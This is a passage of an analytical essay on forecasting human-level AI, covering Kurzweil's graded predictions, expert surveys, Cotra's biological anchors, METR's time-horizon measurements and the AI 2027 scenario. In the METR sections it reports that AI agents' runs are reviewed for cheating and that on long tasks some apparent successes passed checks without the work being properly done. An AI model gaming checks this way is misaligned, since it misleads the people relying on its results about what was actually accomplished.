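The similarity between expert and non-expert forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because journalists who write about AI often get their dates from experts. The spread of the experts' dates is stronger evidence. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the dates had a standard deviation of 26 years even when forecasts beyond 2100 were excluded. Two experts often disagreed by fifty years, which means at least one of them had to be badly wrong.

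The research project AI Impacts later divided the same forecasts into groups narrower than "expert" and found that people who worked specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty between the least optimistic. Futurists were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers. The gap between researchers is not surprising, because somebody who thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to spend a career on it. A poll's result therefore depends heavily on whom the pollsters invite.

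### Judging a forecast before its date

Someone who forecasts AI decades ahead gets almost no feedback until the date arrives, so Armstrong and colleagues proposed ways to examine a forecast before then. Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 is a good one to try them on.

They begin by restating a forecast as a claim that events could prove wrong, which can be hard with philosophical arguments. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine could be a mind, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. No observation could test that conclusion directly, but his argument suggests a weaker, testable claim that AI systems will have trouble reasoning about themselves. Kurzweil's forecast can already be proved wrong, because it has a date and a test, and his bet with Kapor sets the rules.

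The next step is to look for assumptions that the forecaster left out. Many people have calculated when computers will match the brain and assumed that AI will follow. That works only if AI needs no new insight, just what Armstrong and colleagues call grind, meaning steady work and money. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. A century and a half of study had given mathematicians no way to predict when someone would solve it. Kurzweil did discuss software, but he treated brain research as grind because scanners were improving exponentially.

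Armstrong and colleagues also invented a counterfactual check, in which they imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the forecaster's model would still hold. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, in its widest form, covers the evolution of life as well as technology. A few more meteor strikes could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and a worse Black Death might have held back European industry, so this form of the law conflicts with much of what scientists and historians believe. The law does far better when applied only to computing, because it is hard to think of anything short of a collapse of civilisation or of the market economy that would have stopped computers from improving.

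The 2029 date holds up less well under the same check. If the fairly small number of researchers who kept working on neural networks through the 1990s had given up, computers would still have become cheaper, but language models might have come a decade later. The hardware forecast is therefore much more robust than the forecast of what people would do with the hardware.

Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task is repeated, can be broken into parts and gives quick feedback. Weather forecasters, for example, find out the next day whether it rained. Forecasting the first human-level AI is a unique task with no feedback for decades. On tasks like this, experts often do better if they write down a simple model and trust its output over their own impressions. Armstrong and colleagues gave this advice about Kurzweil in particular, after comparing his forecasting record with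 his own assessment of it.

### Kurzweil's marks

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his forecasts for 2009 and counted 127, or 86 per cent, as correct. The 127 included twelve that he called "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two.

Armstrong split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. Statements that had come true by 2011 counted as true. A second group of volunteers rated the statements without randomizing the order. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 forecasts, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who gave more than 3,000 ratings.

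| Marked by | Year forecast | True or weakly true | Could not decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | None | 14%, mostly "partially correct" |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Second group | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Half of the ratings of his forecasts for 2019 were outright "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rejected. His forecasts about virtual reality did especially badly.

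Armstrong and colleagues call the 42 per cent score impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. One was that people would harvest idle computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Since most specific claims about the future are false, the score should be compared with that of other people's forecasts from 1999, marked in the same way, rather than with a coin toss. Nobody has collected a matching set of forecasts.

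The percentages also depend on how the marker divides the text. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), a volunteer pointed to Kurzweil's statements that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Counted separately, Kurzweil scores one out of two, although he was right only that most roads would stay as they were. Splitting can also lower his score. If he forecasts a new kind of display and three uses for it, and the display never catches on, the marker can record one failure or four. Many of his forecasts also depend on the same trend in computing, so they are likely to succeed or fail together.

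Vague wording explains some of the gap between the 86 per cent Kurzweil gave himself and the 42 per cent others gave him. Readers disagreed about how many people have to own something before it is "typical", and one suspected that Kurzweil called a product "common" as soon as a shop sold it. The volunteers who assessed his predictions for 2019 had particular trouble with his statement that scientists now "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions. Some couldn't decide whether it was true, and others thought it had been obvious for centuries. But vagueness doesn't explain the whole gap, because Kurzweil also marked his own predictions generously.

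Kurzweil's defenders say he is early, not wrong. Some of his forecasts fit this description. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that good speech recognition and live translation on a phone had arrived only in the previous few years, and that hardly anyone would have predicted them in 1999 from the methods of the time. But the carbon-nanotube chips he expected show no sign of replacing silicon. He also expected most meetings in 2019 to be remote, which was false that year but became true for many office workers a few months later because of a pandemic.

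If Kurzweil is consistently ten years early, his 2029 forecast becomes 2039. If things take twice as long as he expects, the thirty years from 1999 become sixty, and the forecast becomes 2059. I would not apply either correction to strong AI, because the same reader found that Kurzweil's forecasts about software had done much better than those about hardware and biology. Being early is still a failure, because Armstrong told the volunteers to ask whether a statement would have helped somebody in 1999 to plan, and a person who had invested in virtual reality for 2009 would have lost money.

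### The sceptics' marks

Sceptics make forecasts too, and the same rule should apply to them. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Sceptic | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | The optimism of the time would give way to disappointment | Right |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers might be close to the limit of what they could do | Refuted |
| Brown and Duguid, 2000 | A machine with a five-year-old's language skills was about as far off as ever | Refuted |
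| Kapor, 2002 | No machine will pass the long Turing test by the end of 2029 | Open |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | The Singularity will not arrive by 2045 | Open |
| Brooks, 2017 | Machines as intelligent and conscious as people are well over 100 years away | Open |

Dreyfus later said he had never called these achievements impossible, and Muehlhauser also reads him charitably. Armstrong and colleagues judge him only on what he wrote in 1965, when he concluded that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines and, in the long run, should think about "non-digital automata". This stricter reading is fairer because Simon and Minsky are also held to their original forecasts.

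Armstrong and colleagues drew a forecast of sorts from Searle's Chinese room argument. They reasoned that if brains can produce understanding and programs alone cannot, a machine built from brain-like components should be more likely to pass the Turing test than one that runs on an ordinary computer. In 2014 they thought it was too early to tell. Since then, every system that has come close to passing has run on ordinary digital chips. Searle might reply that he never made this forecast, and that a machine can imitate understanding without having it.

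In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that strong AI, in which he included consciousness, would not arrive for at least a century and might take many hundreds of years. Nobody can confirm this forecast before 2117, but a machine could refute it sooner. Including consciousness makes the forecast harder to refute, because no agreed test for consciousness exists. Even without that condition, progress in language, mathematics and programming since 2017 has not refuted the forecast, though it has made it look much less likely to be right.

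This difference in timing distorts any comparison between the two camps. An optimist's forecast is proved wrong if its date passes without strong AI, but a sceptic's forecast of "not for a century" can't be proved wrong until strong AI exists. Until then, a list of old forecasts will contain many failed predictions from optimists and very few from sceptics, even if strong AI is only a year away.

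### What AI researchers expected

Published forecasts come from people who chose to make them. Surveys partly avoid this self-selection by inviting a defined group. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at six leading AI venues when there would be an even chance of HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 2042. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, and the analysis used 1,580 of them.

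The response rate was 10 per cent, so the sample may be biased. The organisers also think it contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. If those employees expect earlier dates, as the AGI researchers in the older data did, having too few of them makes the combined date later. The answers were more than eighteen months old when the results came out in September 2026.

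This was the fourth round of a series led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the sample sizes. The last column gives the date for a different question, when machines could do every occupation.

| Round | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
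| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

An earlier survey, by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013, produced a median of 2040. The difference between the two surveys doesn't necessarily mean that researchers became more pessimistic between 2013 and 2016. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. About two-thirds of their 170 respondents came from conferences on AGI or on the philosophy of AI. The 29 who came from a list of the most cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050.

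AI Impacts doesn't simply take the middle answer. Some respondents give the probability of HLMI by each of three dates, and others give the years by which the probability reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Analysts fit a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's three answers, showing the probability of arrival by year t, and then average the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. Averaging gives very confident respondents a lot of influence. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95, 30 and 10 per cent, the mean is 45 per cent but the median is 30. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski found that using the median would change the combined forecast considerably, although he had very little confidence that it would be an improvement. He was much more confident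 that the results should show how widely the answers vary, which a single date does not show.

The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when the HLMI date moved 13 years closer. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. The 2023 round also invited people from more conferences, so the two groups differed somewhat, but the date by which every occupation could be automated also moved closer, by 48 years. As the opening section explained, a forecaster's median should drift later if time passes and nothing happens. A sharp move earlier means researchers saw something they had not expected. Either their 2022 forecast was too late or they overreacted to ChatGPT, and the 2024 answers suggest they did not think they had overreacted.

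The recent forecasts fall in the range that made Armstrong and Sotala suspicious. HLMI was forecast to be 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. These forecasts moved into the range over time, whereas the old pattern was that AI stayed twenty years away whatever the year.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that meet the HLMI standard would already be able to do this, so for any year t:

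P(every occupation by t) ≥ P(every task by t)

Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. But respondents in every round have forecast that it will come after HLMI, by 104 years in the 2022 round and 56 years in the 2024 round.

The definition of full automation covers only whether machines could be built, not how long businesses would take to buy them. The need for economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues include in their description of full automation, therefore doesn't explain the delay. The questions also didn't go to different kinds of researcher, because AI Impacts assigned people to them at random.

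The most likely explanation is that the questions make people think about different things. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date. "Every task" is more abstract and brings fewer obstacles to mind. The organisers say they are not sure why the gap is so large.

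The gap is a reason to doubt both dates. Changing the wording moved the answer by 56 years in 2024, while eight years of progress in AI moved the HLMI date by 19. Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions, which would put the date between 2042 and 2098. That makes better use of the data than quoting only 2042, but it doesn't show which group reasoned better. The direction of the change between rounds is more reliable than any one date, because AI Impacts kept the wording the same.

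Wording doesn't affect every question so strongly. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of a question about extinction or something similarly bad got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5 per cent for most and 10 per cent for one. But in another survey that year, by the Forecasting Research Institute, people gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5 per cent when asked for a percentage, and about one in 15 million when asked to complete the phrase "1 in …".

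### Other groups, other dates

The institute also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). In April and May 2026, it asked them about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour. The hypothetical office service in the opening section would just meet this cost limit, at $300 for work that costs $60 when people do it, but its work is only as good as the median professional's.

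In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the experts gave that an 80 per cent chance. The experts' overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent when their conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.50 / 0.80). They gave conditional chances of 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, which puts that year at about 2057.

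That is fifteen years later than the date in the 2024 survey, even though the panel answered more than a year afterwards and could ignore physical work. Other groups expect AGI much sooner. The median forecast in a February 2026 survey of 59 people prominent in AI safety and related fields was 2033. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 44 per cent expected it within five years, although just over half thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample was small, and the poll used a looser definition of AGI that required only the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual work.

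Some of these differences come from definitions and some from who was asked, and nobody has put the same question to all the groups. Averaging the dates would be a mistake, and so would picking the group whose date seems most reasonable and calling that date expert opinion.

### How important they expected it to be

The 2026 panel also rated AI on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of being at Level 8 by 2040, 24 per cent for Level 9 and 11 per cent for Level 10.

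Those figures add up to a 70 per cent chance that AI will at least match electricity within fourteen years, which fairly strongly supports Kurzweil's claim about the century. His comparison with the advent of biology needs at least Level 10, which the experts considered unlikely by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute staff had asked the same question nine months earlier, and the experts who answered both times raised their average rating from 7.86 to 8.06.

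Researchers have been less convinced by Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reported a 2016 survey in which 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 50 per cent thought this unlikely or quite unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. These are opinions about an event without precedent, and experts get no better feedback on their judgments of its importance than on their forecasts of its date.

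### What a poor record justifies

The failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, which people often cite as a reason to expect strong AI later than forecasters say, support that conclusion less well than they seem to. All fifteen failed forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala found were too early, but no forecast could have failed by being too late, because strong AI did not yet exist in 2012.

Forecasts of smaller achievements have been wrong in both directions. The date by which Simon and Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion was thirty years too early. In 2016, the researchers in Grace's survey thought it would take about 34 years for a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. In 2025, about 25 years sooner than they expected, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out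 of 120 on the previous year's exam, on which the best student had scored 90.

Short-range forecasts do better, as the psychology of expert judgement would suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median one-year forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research. Half of those forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, but success over one year is only weak evidence for a forecast of that kind. Even short forecasts can be too cautious. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

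The record of past forecasts justifies Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that people should be much less certain about any date for AI. Suppose a forecaster gives strong AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050, with 10 per cent on either side. If the forecaster then learns that such forecasts are often wrong by 25 years, they should give more than 10 per cent to both the years before 2040 and the years after 2050. Moving the whole window to 2065–2075 would be just as overconfident, and would leave anyone who relied on it unprepared for an early arrival.

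## 2020 to 2026: forecasts from training compute, task length and automated research

Since 2020 several forecasters have published models of when strong AI will arrive. Unlike survey respondents, they show how they reached their dates, so anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and see how far the date moves. The best-known models start from the computation needed to train an AI system, the length of the tasks AI can complete, or how much AI speeds up AI research.

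### Biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) gave dates for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would raise the world economy's annual growth from 2–3 per cent to 20–30 per cent if people used it wherever it was profitable. At 20 per cent, the economy would double in four years.

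Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing power needed to run a program that matched the brain. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train one, which is a total number of operations (FLOP) and not a rate. Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Reduce that amount for each later year, because better algorithms need less computation to reach the same result.
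3. Estimate how much computation a developer could afford each year, given falling prices and rising spending.
4. Calculate the chance that the affordable amount is enough.

The biological anchors are her estimates for the first step. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years, which would be enough to train a machine that learned as efficiently as a child. At the other extreme, training might have to repeat the work of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Most of her anchors fall in between and assume a neural network that does roughly as much computing as a brain but learns as inefficiently as the networks of 2020. According to Epoch AI, she divided 90 per cent of the probability among the anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

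Here is one case, using a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP and round numbers close to her assumptions. A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and twice as much every two and a half years. Better algorithms halve the computation needed over the same period. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles every two years. In 2025 a developer can therefore afford the equivalent of:

10⁹ dollars × (4 × 10¹⁷) FLOP per dollar × 4 for better algorithms = 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

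The requirement is about 6 million times larger, which is 22.6 doublings. Spending contributes half a doubling a year, and prices and algorithms contribute 0.4 each, so the system arrives after about 17 years, in 2042.

Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements. If her six anchors have weights w₁ to w₆ and uncertain requirements R₁ to R₆, and C(t) is the affordable computation in year t, then:

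chance of arrival by year t = w₁P(R₁ ≤ C(t)) + … + w₆P(R₆ ≤ C(t))

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Cotra's forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by about 2052. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, according to AI Prophecy Index's *Thinker Profile*. She had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would soon lead to the remaining capabilities.

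The weakest assumption is that the brain's computation is a good guide to how much a machine will need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that a thinking machine will also need 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy differently, and he saw no better reason to expect them to need the same amount of computation. He also expected strong AI to come from new ideas, which would make estimates for 2020's algorithms irrelevant.

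Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, defended the report in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*. He thought its method was the best available for making a best guess, and argued that the anchors were better for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. This defence is reasonable, but the bounds are 17 orders of magnitude apart, which is too wide to help much with planning.

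Yudkowsky's point about algorithms has held up better than the report's figures for them. If the computation needed in the example above halves every eight months, which is closer to what happened with language models, the date moves from 2042 to 2032, even with the same estimate of the brain.

Recent models have also used little training computation compared with the anchors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If algorithms have improved at the faster rate since 2020, that is equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁸ in Cotra's terms, still 200,000 times smaller than 10³⁴. Either transformative AI needs far more training than today's models get, or most of her anchors were much too high. Her forecast is still open because the world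 economy is not growing at 20 per cent a year, but few people in 2020 would have expected models this capable from so little computation.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures what AI systems can already do and follows the trend, without estimating how much computation intelligence needs. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. One of the tasks, which takes a specialist about eight hours, is to speed up a Python program by running it on a graphics chip.

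METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For some tasks it has only estimates.
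2. It runs the AI six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, and people review suspicious successes for cheating.
3. It fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success on a task of any length.

If t is the length of a task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is the steepness of the curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the AI has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding on a one-hour task, 80 per cent on a three-hour task and 25 per cent on a 36-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore three hours.

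The 12 hours measure how hard the task is for a person. The AI usually takes a fraction of that time when it succeeds. Its chance of success also varies from one 12-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. METR first estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

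The 2025 paper found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster towards the end. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses more tasks, puts the doubling time at 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the results for several leading models:

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
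|---|---|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The result for Opus 4.6 surprised even people who track these figures professionally. Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she notes that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after the previous version.

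But the trend is least certain for the newest models. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, it also added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in October METR still listed Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a time horizon.

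### From a 12-hour task to a month-long one

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times the horizon of Opus 4.6, or 3.8 doublings. The table counts from February 2026 and uses doubling times of seven months, from the 2025 paper, and 129 days, which Metavert gives as METR's current estimate for the period since 2023. The first and last rows use the ends of METR's confidence interval.

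| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | Month-long tasks at 129 days per doubling | At seven months per doubling |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | July 2026 | November 2026 |

With a starting point of 12 hours, the choice of trend changes the forecast date by ten months. The uncertainty in the starting point matters more. In the bottom row, the milestone has already passed, although METR has no tasks that could confirm it.

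These dates are for a 50 per cent success rate. If β is 1, an 80 per cent horizon of a month needs two more doublings and arrives in February 2028 or June 2029. The horizon for 99 per cent, which is nearer to what an employer expects of a careful person, is a ninety-ninth of h. An AI with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent would therefore reach 99 per cent only on tasks of up to about seven minutes. A 99 per cent horizon of a month would need 6.6 more doublings than a 50 per cent horizon of a month, and would arrive two to four years later.

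The faster trend may not last. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that succeeds. Companies could increase this training rapidly while it used only a small part of their computing budgets. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do, so the writer expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027.

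### Do time horizons apply to real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually check the answers, but most jobs are messier. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In a test described in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes, even though all the changes had passed a popular benchmark's automated checks.

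OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for work inside an AI company. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of agents working alone on research tasks rose as follows:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, OpenAI's agents failed on most real tasks of a few hours, eight months after METR had estimated a public model's time horizon at 12 hours. The agents' success rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

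The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research, and that the gap is widening. Whether he is right depends on which success rate is used. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's four numbers gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on four numbers, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, they suggest that agents' ability to do harder work some of the time is improving much faster than their reliability. METR, by contrast, finds that its 50 and 80 per cent horizons grow at very similar rates.

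Unreliability matters less when failures are easy to notice. If a program has good tests, somebody can run the agent again after a failure, so a 50 per cent success rate is valuable. It is worth much less when a mistake is expensive or hard to spot. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged that in at least 16 per cent of apparent successes the agent had passed the check without properly doing the work.

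METR says an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an experienced employee for a day. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and somebody who already knows the project might need far less time. Horizons in other fields can also be much shorter than in software.

The best reply is that these problems only delay progress. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. A field where horizons are a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or again two to four years. Evidence from practice also supports this reply. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, but newer tools speed them up. The reply holds only if the trend continues in each field, and nobody has shown that it will in fields where success is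 hard to judge, which is also where training by trial and error is hardest.

### AI 2027

Extending a trend assumes that whatever produced it stays the same. If AI takes over AI research, progress could speed up, as in Good's intelligence explosion. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario based on this idea. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates coding early in 2027. Its AI systems then speed up research, and it has superintelligence by the end of the year.

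Forecasts of this type estimate when AI will be able to do some part of AI research, how much faster research will then go, and how soon the next milestone will follow at that speed. If AI doubles the speed of research, progress that used to take a year takes six months. If each year's worth of progress doubles the speed again, the next year's worth takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and the whole sequence fits inside a single year. But if the need to run experiments limits the speed-up to a factor of two, each year's worth takes six months however good the AI becomes.

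The weakest assumption is therefore that faster coding means faster research. If coding takes up half of researchers' time and AI makes it 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.9 times as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/20) = 1.9

Even instant coding could not speed up the work more than twofold. For a larger speedup, AI has to choose better experiments or do the rest of the work as well.

Kokotajlo and Lifland now revise these forecasts every few months at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. Their model's first milestone is the automated coder, a system so useful for coding that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

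At that point they dated the automated coder from METR's time horizons. By August they had serious doubts about this, because nobody knows which horizon would be long enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to use the amount by which AI speeds up programmers, which they call uplift. An uplift of 1 means no change. They assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

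months until the automated coder = D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is the current uplift, U is the uplift at which the coder has arrived and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5. The excess of uplift over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so the coder arrives in May 2028. With a current uplift of 1.04, which he treated as something like a lower bound, it would arrive in 2030.

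Much of the evidence for u and D comes from surveys that asked Anthropic employees to judge their own productivity. The average answer rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the programmers whom AI slowed down in METR's early-2025 trial believed it had sped them up. A constant bias would affect u more than D, but the bias may have grown if employees became more enthusiastic as the tools improved.

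The forecasters also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. This agreement is weaker evidence for those dates than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events up to the end of 2025. They concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They raised the figure to about 75 per cent in July 2026 and put it between 70 and 90 per cent in August.

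| Prediction | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of software repairs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

In the scenario, the takeoff starts in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), so the takeoff would start around December 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors thought even this was too early, because they expected growth in computing and staff to slow. Allowing for that slowdown, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

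Like Kurzweil, they graded their own predictions, but more strictly. They published a spreadsheet of the results and chose to average by category, which gave a lower score in February than the 75 per cent they would have got by averaging individual predictions. Their time-horizon prediction scores 104 per cent against the model they had meant to use and 66 per cent against the line on their published graph, which contained an error.

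The grades show that the authors forecast 2025 rather well. This is much weaker evidence for the takeoff, because the predictions for 2025 mostly continued existing trends, while the scenario's distinctive claims are about 2027. A forecaster who expected research to hit a bottleneck in 2027 could have made nearly the same predictions for 2025. The estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research is more relevant, and by February the authors had decided that their original figure for early 2025 was too high.

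### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

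Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of their individual gains did not carry through to the company's results, much as one would expect from the coding example.

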